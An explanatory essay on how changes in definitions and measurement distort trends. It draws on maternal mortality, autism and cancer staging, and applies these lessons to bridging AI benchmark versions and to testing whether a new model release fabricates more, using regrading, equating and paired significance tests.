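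Rossen and colleagues estimated that the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates raised the reported maternal death rate by an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births. After adjusting for this, they found no significant change in the rate from 1999 to 2017. Park and colleagues found a smaller effect of 6.78 deaths per 100,000 births, or 66 percent of the rise from 2000 to 2019, according to HealthDay's *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates tied to increase in reported rates* (2025). Age probably explains part of the difference, because Park and colleagues included only women aged 15 to 44, while Rossen and colleagues also included older women, for whom the checkbox had by far the largest effect.

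Other estimates vary even more. *Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012* attributes 31 percent of the rise to the new certificate and about as much to obesity. Rossen and colleagues cite a study that attributed 90 percent of the rise between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012 to the checkbox. These studies cover different years and different sets of states, so they needn't agree. The lowest estimate may be the weakest, because obesity was rising while states were adopting the certificate, and a regression can easily attribute part of the effect of one to the other.

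*Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* argues that the checkbox can't fully explain the rise in rates. Half the states had adopted it by 2007, and rates kept rising after that. This is not very strong evidence, because the other half were still adopting it over the next ten years. Rates also rose from 2018 to 2019, when every state already had the checkbox, which is harder to dismiss but covers only one year. The paper's strongest point is that a change to the certificate can't explain the large gap between Black and white women.

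The corrected figures still show real increases. In the analysis by Park and colleagues, the adjusted rate stayed between 6.75 and 10.24 per 100,000 births until 2021, when it reached 18.86 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It fell back to 10.23 the next year.

Adjusting for the checkbox makes all years comparable, but it doesn't establish which count is right. The old certificates missed maternal deaths, and the new ones include deaths that weren't maternal. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a review of several countries, found that checkboxes increased the number of both true and false maternal deaths recorded. In Texas, reviewers examined 147 recorded maternal deaths and found no evidence of a recent pregnancy in about half.

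Small error rates have large effects here because so few of the women who die are pregnant. Suppose 10,000 women in their forties and early fifties die in a state, 5 of them from causes related to pregnancy. If doctors tick the box by mistake on 0.5 percent of the certificates, they add 50 false maternal deaths to the 5 real ones. This is probably why the checkbox added 145 deaths per 100,000 births among women over 40, compared with 6 among women aged 30 to 34.

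Since 2018, federal statisticians have ignored the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates for women over 44. This should remove many of the errors, but *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* found that most maternal deaths recorded in 2016 and 2017 were identified only by the checkbox. Official rates are still more than 50 percent higher than those from a separate federal surveillance system, according to *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022*.

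### Splitting a rise into parts

In Denmark, two changes affected autism statistics within a year of each other. In 1994 Danish psychiatrists moved to the ICD-10 criteria, which recognize a broader range of autism. In 1995 the national register, which had covered only inpatients, began to include people diagnosed as hospital outpatients.

Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, followed nearly 678,000 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991. A child born in 1980 was about 14 when the diagnostic criteria changed, and one born in 1991 was about 3. The researchers could therefore compare children who reached a given age before the changes with children who reached it afterward. They then calculated how much of the rise in prevalence from one birth year to the next remained after adjusting for the changes.

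| Change | Share of the rise explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnostic criteria alone | 33% | 0 to 70% |
| Outpatients in the register alone | 42% | 14 to 69% |
| Both | 60% | 33 to 87% |

The first two shares add up to 75 percent, not 60, because the effects can multiply. Suppose a country has 100 diagnoses a year, one change raises the count by half, and another doubles it. The total is then 300, a rise of 200. Undoing only the first change removes 100 diagnoses and undoing only the second removes 150, which adds up to 250, but undoing both removes only 200.

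The intervals are wide, partly because the two changes came so close together. The remaining 40 percent may not be a real increase in autism. Parents and doctors also became more aware of the condition over these years, and the model couldn't separate this from a real rise because the change in awareness had no specific date.

### Stage migration

A change in classification can affect survival rates as well as counts. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) describes how this happens. It is named after the American comedian's joke that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states.

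Suppose doctors divide 200 cancer patients into an early and a late stage, with 100 in each. Of the early patients, 78 survive for a year, and of the late patients, 20. Then a new scan shows that 30 of the early patients have small tumors elsewhere in the body, so doctors reclassify them as late. Half of these 30 survive the year. Nobody's treatment or outcome changes:

| | Survival, old staging | Survival, new staging |
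|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 78 of 100 (78%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Late stage | 20 of 100 (20%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |
| All patients | 98 of 200 (49%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |

Survival improves in both stages because the reclassified patients do worse than the average for the stage they leave and better than the average for the stage they join.

Feinstein and colleagues found this among lung cancer patients. Those who began treatment in 1977 had better six-month survival at every stage than those treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964, but their scans were also more advanced. When the researchers regrouped the patients by their symptoms, which scans don't affect, survival was about the same in both periods.

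Checking the combined rate reveals the illusion in the invented example, but that check isn't always enough. In the lung cancer study, the combined rate had also improved, apparently because newer methods found the disease earlier, so survival was measured from an earlier date.

The wider definition of AIDS probably had a similar effect. It reclassified people with very low CD4 counts from having HIV without AIDS to having AIDS. Of the people reported under the new criteria in 1993, 88 percent were alive at the time of the report, compared with 66 percent of those reported under the old ones. The reclassified people were healthier than most existing AIDS patients but presumably sicker than most others with HIV. Survival should therefore have risen in both groups, even without better treatment.

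### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Double coding | Records with enough detail to apply both definitions | The mix of cases has changed since the year of the sample |
| Growth model | Frequent counts before and after the change, and a disease that spreads predictably | Growth or testing changed at about the same time |
| Stable subset | A record of which criteria each case met | The new criteria affect how people report the old ones |
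| Staggered adoption | Places that made the same change at different times | Something else changed along with the definition |
| Splitting a trend | Individual records over many years, and the date of each change | The changes came close together, or a gradual one has no date |

Researchers can test some of these weaknesses. For example, if states had introduced electronic death registration along with the checkbox, the new system might have altered the figures for everyone. Rossen and colleagues therefore also ran their models on girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, whose deaths are coded without using the checkbox. A jump in those groups would have suggested another cause.

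Double coding usually requires the fewest assumptions, because it compares the same cases under both definitions. It can be done long after a change if someone has kept the records. For example, federal statisticians recoded the maternal deaths of 2015 and 2016 as if the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates didn't exist. The count with the checkbox was about three times as high overall, and more than 14 times as high for women aged 40 and over.

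But recoding can't recover what people would have written on a different form. A doctor who has ticked the box may see no need to mention the pregnancy again under the cause of death. If so, some of those deaths would have counted as maternal on the old certificate but don't in the recoded data, and the ratio of three overstates the effect of the checkbox.

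## Joining results from before and after a change of benchmark

Federal statisticians could count the same deaths under two rules because they had kept the certificates. A tester who changes a benchmark can do the same with a model's old answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save every response in full, with the prompt, the date and the exact versions of the model and the grader.
2. If the definition or the grader changes, regrade the old responses under the new rule.
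3. If the questions or the prompt change, run several models on both versions. Regrading isn't enough, because the old responses answer different questions.
4. Divide each model's new rate by its old one, and see how much this ratio varies between models.
5. If it varies little compared with the differences that matter, use it to convert the results of models that can't be rerun. Otherwise, mark a break in the series and don't compare results across it.

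### Recounting the invented package names

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the study of invented package names in code, is a good test of these steps because its author, Aleksandr Churilov, regraded its responses. The first three versions of the paper checked names against package lists from 2025. For the fourth, in November 2026, Churilov checked the same responses against the live registries and tightened several rules.

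For every model, the largest correction concerned import statements. A Python package can have a different name from the module that programmers import from it. For example, people install PyYAML but write "import yaml". The earlier versions counted some of these module names as invented packages even though the code was correct. Churilov also removed names that no registry would accept, such as names containing spaces, and packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the 2025 lists.

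| | Old count | New count | Ratio | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,394 | 1,098 | 0.79 | 4.62% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,866 | 1,407 | 0.75 | 5.41% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,974 | 1,625 | 0.82 | 5.80% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,531 | 1,251 | 0.82 | 5.89% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,190 | 982 | 0.83 | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| All five | 7,955 | 6,363 | 0.80 | | |

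The rates are shares of all package mentions. None of the fall comes from the models, since both counts use the same responses.

The recount needed dates as well as text, because by November 25 of the names that models had invented had since been registered as real packages. Checking only whether a package exists today would have missed those fabrications.

Churilov also found gaps in the study's records. Applying the old method to the stored responses gave rates of 4.61 to 6.08 percent, close to the published 4.62 to 6.10. But the number of Python names that all five models had invented was 121, while the published figure was 109. Testers would do well to save the program that produced each published number along with the responses.

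### How far to trust a single ratio

Suppose Churilov had lost Sonnet's responses and had to estimate its new count from the other four models. Their combined ratio is 0.81, which gives 1,519 invented names for Sonnet, 8 percent more than the actual 1,407. Even the ratio for all five models, which includes Sonnet, gives a count that is 6 percent too high.

An error of 6 percent has a much larger effect on the differences between models. Under the new count, Sonnet's rate is 0.68 percentage points below Gemini's, but multiplying both old rates by 0.80 gives a gap of only 0.31 points.

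Sonnet's ratio is low because no registry would accept 9 percent of the names in its old count, compared with 0.6 to 3.2 percent for the other models. If Sonnet had produced such names as rarely as Gemini, its ratio would have been about 0.82, in line with most of the others. The ratio therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes a model makes, and converted results will be less accurate for a model that makes unusual ones.

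With ratios from *k* models, a rough 95 percent range for the ratio of one more model is

mean ratio ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ratios, and *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom (2.78 for five models). The five ratios have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the range is 0.71 to 0.89. The range assumes that the extra model resembles the five.

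An old rate of 5.5 percent would convert to between 3.9 and 4.9 percent. The five models' new rates range only from 3.6 to 5.0 percent, so the conversion could hardly rank a sixth model among them. It could still show that a new release with a rate of 2 percent was an improvement. Using twenty models with the same spread would narrow the range of the conversion ratio only to 0.74 to 0.87, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between models.

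The ratio of new to old scores may also change with the level of the score. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the old and new horizons of seven models on a logarithmic scale, where a constant ratio would give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At a slope of 1.21, a model whose horizon was twice another's on the old tasks would have a horizon about 2.3 times as long as the other's on the new ones.

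Changing the benchmark can affect the trend as well as the individual scores. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. Changes to the analysis can also affect models unevenly. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent and earlier models' horizons by less.

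Seven models are too few to measure a slope precisely. Costa calculates that a bridge study would need roughly 23 to 31 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10 percent. Few testers will still have that many models available, which is another reason to prefer regrading where possible. Costa also recommends a panel that covers the whole range of old scores and several model families.

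### The 2024 baseline

Churilov's study repeats an earlier one, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which found that commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, on average. Four of the five 2026 models are above that average under Churilov's old count, but none is under the new count.

But the recount changed only the 2026 figures. The March 2025 revision of the earlier paper still gives the 2024 average as 5.2 percent, Churilov uses that figure, and there seems to be no published recount of it. If a recount lowered the 2024 average by 4 percent of its value, to 5.0 percent, GPT-5.4-mini would be above it again. A cut of 9 percent would also put DeepSeek and Gemini above it. A cut of a fifth, like the one in the 2026 figures, would leave only Haiku and, very narrowly, Sonnet below it.

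Applying Churilov's ratio of 0.80 to the 2024 figure would be a mistake, though, because Spracklen and colleagues collected names differently. They took some from installation commands but got most by asking each model to list the packages that its code or the task required. For GPT-4 Turbo, installation commands supplied less than 2 percent of the Python names. They deliberately ignored import statements, the source of Churilov's largest correction. Without that correction, the ratio for the five 2026 models would have been 0.91.

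The 2024 figure may contain a different error. Python's standard library modules, such as "math", need no installation and so don't appear in the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations counted these modules as invented. In the paper's test of eight small open models, this mistake raised the Python rate from 24.7 to 32.3 percent. The ratio of the correct rate to the inflated one varied from 0.67 to 0.83, depending on which of eight methods the models used to produce their answers.

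There is some evidence that the 2024 study avoided this mistake. Early versions of Churilov's study used the 2024 study's package lists and followed its approach to extracting names, and none of the names they flagged belonged to the standard library. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two studies collected names differently.

Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts and the generated code, and they offer the full results to verified researchers, so a recount looks feasible. A recount still wouldn't make the two studies fully comparable, because a model asked for a list of packages may make different mistakes from those found in the code it wrote. Until someone applies one method to both sets of models, the change from four models above the 2024 average to none doesn't show whether models have improved.

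### Standardizing the mix of questions

A fabrication rate can also change because the mix of questions has changed. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of easy questions wrong and 40 percent of hard ones. On a test with 70 percent easy questions, its error rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19 percent. If the next version has 40 percent easy questions, the same model's error rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40, or 28 percent.

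Epidemiologists have this problem with age. A town with many old people has a higher death rate than a young town, even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. To compare the towns, epidemiologists calculate the death rate that each would have if both had the same mix of ages. The formula for this, called direct standardization, is

standardized rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is the rate for one group and each *w* is that group's share of a fixed standard population. With a standard mix of half easy and half hard questions, the model's error rate is 25 percent on both versions of the test.

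The package studies need the same treatment. The 2024 average of 5.2 percent is the plain mean of six rates, for three GPT models in two languages, so Python and JavaScript have equal weight. The overall rates for 2026 pool all mentions, and around 70 percent of these are Python. The last column of this table gives the languages equal weight throughout:

| | Python | JavaScript | As published | Equal weights |
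|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three GPT models, 2024 | 4.47% | 5.98% | 5.2% | 5.22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 3.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 3.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 4.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 4.22% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 4.31% |

Standardizing makes the 2026 models look better. The highest of their five rates is now 4.31 percent, so a recount would have to cut the 2024 average by more than 17 percent to bring it below that rate.

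The table also shows opposite changes in the two languages, which the average hides. All five models have less than half the 2024 rate in JavaScript, but four of the five have a higher rate in Python. Someone who writes only Python has no reason to think that models have improved. Part of the rise in Python may come from the counting, because Churilov's list of module names covers only about 1,157 common modules, and the count of inventions still includes some rarer modules that exist.

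Ignoring the mix of languages can also make models with different rates look equal. Churilov describes the best 2026 model, Haiku at 3.63 percent, as practically level with the best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo at 3.59 percent. But the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python, and Haiku's Python rate is 4.38 percent. In JavaScript, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 4.00 percent, about twice Haiku's.

Standardizing requires separate rates for each type of question, which many leaderboards don't publish. It also assumes that the questions within each type are equally hard in both versions. This assumption is reasonable for the package studies, which used the same prompts, but would be doubtful for AA-Omniscience, where many questions changed in version 1.1.

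### Anchor questions

Examiners who write a new test every year have to deal with changes in difficulty. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that the same score on different sets of questions represents different levels of ability. The usual solution is to put some of the same questions, called anchors, in both tests. Adjusting the scores to make them comparable is called equating.

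In this invented example, a tester replaces most of a benchmark but keeps 200 anchor questions. Nobody can run Kestrel 1 any more, so it has results only on the old version, while Kestrel 2 has results only on the new one.

| | Wrong on the anchors | Wrong on the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel 1, old version | 25% | 20% |
| Kestrel 2, new version | 15% | 28% |

The error rate on the whole test rose, but on the questions that both releases answered it fell. The new version is evidently harder.

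The tester can estimate how Kestrel 1 would have done on the new version by using odds, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all other answers. Under the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, the odds of a wrong answer differ between two test-takers by the same factor on every question. On the anchors, the odds are 25/75 for Kestrel 1 and 15/85 for Kestrel 2, so Kestrel 1's are 1.89 times as high. Kestrel 2's odds on the new version are 28/72, or 0.39. Multiplying by 1.89 gives 0.73 for Kestrel 1, which is an error rate of about 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for Kestrel 2. This is approximate because the factor applies to single questions, and the questions in a test vary in difficulty.

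Costa's comparison of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro gives slight support for using odds. If scores on the two tests differed by a constant ratio, the slope on a logarithmic scale would be 1, but for six models it was 1.98. On a log-odds scale the slope was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if the odds differed by a constant ratio. Six models are too few to establish this firmly, and the two tests differ in more than difficulty.

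The anchors add their own uncertainty. With 200 anchors, chance alone would allow Kestrel 1's error rate on the new version to be anywhere from about 31 to 55 percent. The range would be somewhat narrower if the releases tend to miss the same questions. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) carries this uncertainty into later results by repeating the link for many plausible sets of question difficulties. A tester who makes the link once and treats it as exact will be too confident in every later comparison.

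The anchors' difficulty also has to suit the models being compared. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a question as an anchor only if at least one model in a reference panel has a success rate between 20 and 80 percent on it, and warns that the resulting scale is unreliable for models outside the panel's range. If a new release answers all 200 anchors correctly, the anchors show that it is better than the old release but not by how much.

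Because anchors stay in use longer than other questions, they have more time to leak into training data. Suppose Kestrel 2 had seen some of the anchors in training, and would have got 20 percent of them wrong if it hadn't. Without the leak, the estimate for Kestrel 1 on the new version would be 34 percent, not 42, so the leak would have more than doubled the apparent improvement.

Two versions of a benchmark can be linked through shared test-takers instead of shared questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that people can rarely sit every version of an exam, whereas a language model can answer every question in a benchmark. The third step of the procedure, running several models on both versions, is this kind of equating.

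Testers can do the same for graders by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled responses and regrading it whenever the grader changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried this with language models that score essays. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13 percent of the scale, and regrading 20 essays detected four of the five shifts the researchers found.

Fabrication rates are harder to equate than most exam scores because they depend on how readily a model declines to answer as well as on its ability to answer correctly. The Rasch model describes each test-taker by ability alone, but harder questions might make one release decline more and another guess more. A tester can allow for this by equating the share of questions attempted and the error rate over attempts separately, then multiplying them to get the error rate over all questions.

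### Epoch AI's common scale

The research group Epoch AI uses a related method to put many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number as 41. The benchmarks don't need to share any questions, because models that have taken several of them provide the link. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

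Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Fitting the equation to the known scores gives estimates of all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near either end give little information about ability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

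The slopes show why a single ratio often can't convert one benchmark's scores to another's. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on Epoch AI's scale, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope:

| Capability | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 0.64 |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 1.22 |

A tester who calculated the ratio from weak models and applied it to a strong one would predict an ARC-AGI score of 38 percent instead of 72.

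The index measures general capability, so it can't show whether a release fabricates less. Testers could apply the same method to fabrication benchmarks if enough models had been tested on several of them, but the assumption that one number describes a model would probably be a bigger problem there. It is only roughly true even for capability, since Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. With fabrication, a cautious model that knows little and a knowledgeable one that guesses could have the same error rate on one benchmark and very different rates on another.

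A combined scale has other weaknesses. Ho and colleagues use average scores, not answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar scale to track AI prices. It first fits a set of anchor benchmarks on their own, so that recent benchmarks with few scores don't distort the link between older and newer models.

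A combined scale is also harder to interpret than a rate, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes of Epoch AI's index. A reader can turn an error rate of 5 percent into an expected number of false answers, but can't interpret five points on a combined scale that way until someone converts them back into a score on a particular benchmark.

### Where the analogy with disease fails

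Testers can regrade a stored response using the complete text that the original grader saw, whereas epidemiologists working from a death certificate have only a doctor's summary of the illness. If only the definition or the grader changes, testers can therefore count every case under both the old and new rules. They cannot do this if the prompt changes, which is like introducing a new certificate form, because regrading cannot show how a model would have answered different instructions.

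Joining the results sometimes requires the tester to run the old model again, and developers retire old models. Epidemiologists can usually apply both the old and new definitions of a disease to new cases, because diseases seldom disappear when their definitions change, but a retired model produces no new answers. The best time for a bridge study is therefore before the old model is retired, even if the new version of the benchmark isn't quite finished.

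The model behind a name can also change. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general label, "deepseek-chat", but data returned with responses from the same period named a different model, deepseek-v4-flash. Anyone who reran the test under that label today might be testing a different model. Testers can avoid this problem with freely downloadable models by keeping a copy.

The growth model that Tsang and colleagues used for COVID-19 has no good equivalent for fabrication rates either, because these rates don't follow a steady trend. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was far below its predecessor's, and no change of definition explains the drop. A jump in a chart of fabrication rates could be a real change, a change in measurement or both.

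The most important difference is in the denominator. A country's death rate refers to the people who live there, and epidemiologists can take a standard mix of ages from a census. There is no census of questions, so nobody can say what share of them is hard, and neither 19 nor 28 percent in the earlier example is the model's true error rate. Costa recommends that testers state which population their results are meant to represent. The prompts people send to a chatbot are the most natural candidate, but they differ between companies, outsiders can't see them, and people may ask harder questions as models improve.

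Testers can partly avoid this problem by publishing a rate for each type of question, so that readers can apply their own weights. A law firm that expects 90 percent of its questions to be hard would calculate an error rate of 37 percent for the model in that example, whichever version of the test the rates came from.

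## Testing whether a new release fabricates more, and reporting the result

Two releases' fabrication rates can differ by chance, even if both answer the same questions under the same rules. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and another set of equally hard questions would give slightly different rates. Before calling a higher rate a regression (a real worsening between releases), a tester has to work out how large a difference chance could produce.

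Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that developers tended to print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was statistically significant, and adapted methods for such tests from other sciences to language models. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the rate on such a sample and the rate on the whole set. For a rate *r* on *n* questions, it is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate.

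### What to settle before the test

Testers should name one main fabrication rate before they see the results. The rate can use any of several denominators, and for long answers it can count either claims or whole responses, so a tester who chooses afterwards can often find a rate that supports the conclusion they prefer.

The tester also needs a margin, the smallest worsening that would matter. This depends on how people use the model, so the tester can't get it from statistics. If a help desk sends a model 1,000 questions a day, a rise of 1 percentage point in the error rate over all questions means 10 more false answers a day. If staff could catch 10 more but not 20, a margin of 1 point would be reasonable. A hospital that asks about drug doses would want a much smaller margin.

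The tester should keep everything except the release the same, including the prompt, tools, reasoning effort and grader. If the models can search the web, the tester should run both releases in the same week, because the web changes. The grader shouldn't know which release wrote each answer.

Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, may differ between tests of a non-reasoning release and its reasoning successor. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets it to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. The company also retries a failed request up to 30 times and reviews by hand any question that still has no response. Testers need a rule for failed requests because counting them as abstentions would wrongly lower the fabrication rate.

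### Testing paired results

Suppose two invented releases, Tern 1 and Tern 2, answer the same 3,000 questions. "Not wrong" includes abstentions and partly correct answers.

| | Tern 1 wrong | Tern 1 not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 2 wrong | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| Tern 2 not wrong | 130 | 2,290 | 2,420 |
| Total | 530 | 2,470 | 3,000 |

The error rate over all questions rose from 17.7 to 19.3 percent. Both releases were wrong on the same 400 questions, and neither was wrong on 2,290 others, so the increase comes entirely from the 310 questions that only one release got wrong. If the releases were equally prone to error, each would be expected to account for about 155 of those errors. The new release made 180 of them and the old release made 130.

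McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. If only the new release got *b* questions wrong and only the old one got *c* wrong, then

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

This gives 50²/310, or 8.1. With no real difference between the releases, chance would produce a value at least this high about 5 times in 1,000 (*p* = 0.005).

A tester who had only the two totals might treat them as coming from separate sets of questions, and would reach a different conclusion:

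| | Standard error, in points | 95% interval for the rise, in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 1.00 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.10 |
| Paired results | 0.59 | 0.5 to 2.8 | 0.005 |

The paired standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N*. It is smaller because the same questions tend to be hard for both releases, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out. Miller gives an equivalent formula for a tester who knows each release's standard error and the correlation between their scores:

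SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

The correlation between the two Terns' results is 0.66. With separate samples, the tester would need about 8,800 questions for each release to get the same precision. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra questions, only a record of each model's result on each question.

McNemar's test works for the error rate over all questions, where both releases have the same denominator. The denominators differ for the error rate over attempts, so the tester can use a bootstrap instead. A program draws 3,000 questions at random from the 3,000, allowing repeats, calculates each release's rate on them and records the difference. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but appropriate for more complicated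 measures. For long answers, the program should draw whole answers rather than single claims, because false claims tend to occur together in the same answer.

### Comparing the rise with the margin

The interval for Tern's rise, 0.5 to 2.8 points, is entirely above zero, so Tern 2 very probably does fabricate more. But it includes the margin of 1 point. The tester has shown that there is a rise without showing that it is large enough to matter, and hasn't ruled that out either. These are the possible results with a margin of 1 point:

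| 95% interval for the rise, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.2 to 3.0 | A rise large enough to matter |
| 0.5 to 2.8 | A rise, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | A rise too small to matter |
| −0.6 to 0.7 | No rise large enough to matter |
| −1.5 to 2.4 | Too little evidence to conclude anything |

The last two intervals both include zero, so a report might describe either result as "no significant difference", but only the first of the two supports a developer's statement that the new release is no worse. Almost any two models will show no significant difference if the test is small enough. In Miller's example with two fictional models, a 2.5-point gap on a test with 5,000 questions is significant, while a 3.1-point gap on a test with 164 questions is not.

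Miller recommends a power analysis, which checks in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest. For paired results, the number that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise is roughly

*N* = 7.85 × *d* / δ²

where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one release gets wrong and δ is the rise. If *d* is 10 percent, detecting a rise of 1 point takes about 7,850 questions, and a rise of 2 points takes about 1,960. A test with 3,000 questions, the size of the current AA-Omniscience, can reliably detect a rise of about 1.6 points. If the tester cares about a smaller one, it is better to know that before paying for the runs.

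### Running each question more than once

Some of the 310 questions on which the two Tern releases differed would have come out differently if the test were repeated. The tester can estimate how many by running Tern 1 twice. If its two runs disagree on 200 questions, much of the apparent difference between the releases is random variation between runs of the same release.

Running every question several times reduces this noise. For each question, the tester calculates the share of runs that each release got wrong, subtracts one share from the other, and averages the differences across questions. Miller calculates the benefit for a single model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Two runs per question reduce the variance of its score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds,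 because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Repeating each question can help more than this when comparing two releases, because pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. In Miller's example, if the two releases' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, asking each question four times instead of once reduces the variance of the difference by about 71 percent.

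Five runs of the same 3,000 questions produce 15,000 answers, but a tester can't analyze them as answers to 15,000 separate questions. If a model answered each question the same way in every run, the extra runs would add no information, yet treating the answers as separate would make the calculated standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise with fewer runs, because it changes the model's behavior and may not improve precision. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it scores either 0 or 1 on each question, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, so the tester gains no precision and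 can no longer reduce the variance by repeating the test.

Artificial Analysis runs each AA-Omniscience question once, although it repeats several of its smaller tests three or five times. This is a sensible use of money, since adding questions reduces the error from both variation between questions and variation between runs, while repeating questions reduces only the second. But a tester who has a fixed set of questions and wants to detect a small change should run each question more than once.

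### Questions that come in groups

Many tests have several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of the related questions wrong, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an allowance for this:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Allowing for groups | Ratio |
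|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

To adjust the standard error for groups of related questions, multiply the deviations from the average score for each pair of questions in a group, then add up the products. The adjustment barely changes the standard error if scores within groups are unrelated, and it makes each group count as a single question if they are identical.

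Grouping could make the rise for the Terns statistically insignificant. Suppose their 3,000 questions consist of 600 groups of five, and the differences between the releases are correlated at 0.3 within groups. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5. The interval for the rise widens to between just below zero and 3.4 points, and *p* rises from 0.005 to about 0.055.

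### Many comparisons

If two releases are equally reliable, comparing them on each of AA-Omniscience's 42 topics at the usual 5 percent significance threshold will produce, on average, about two significant differences by chance. If the topics are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴², or 88 percent. An article reporting that the new release has a sudden problem with maritime law could easily be based on one of these chance differences.

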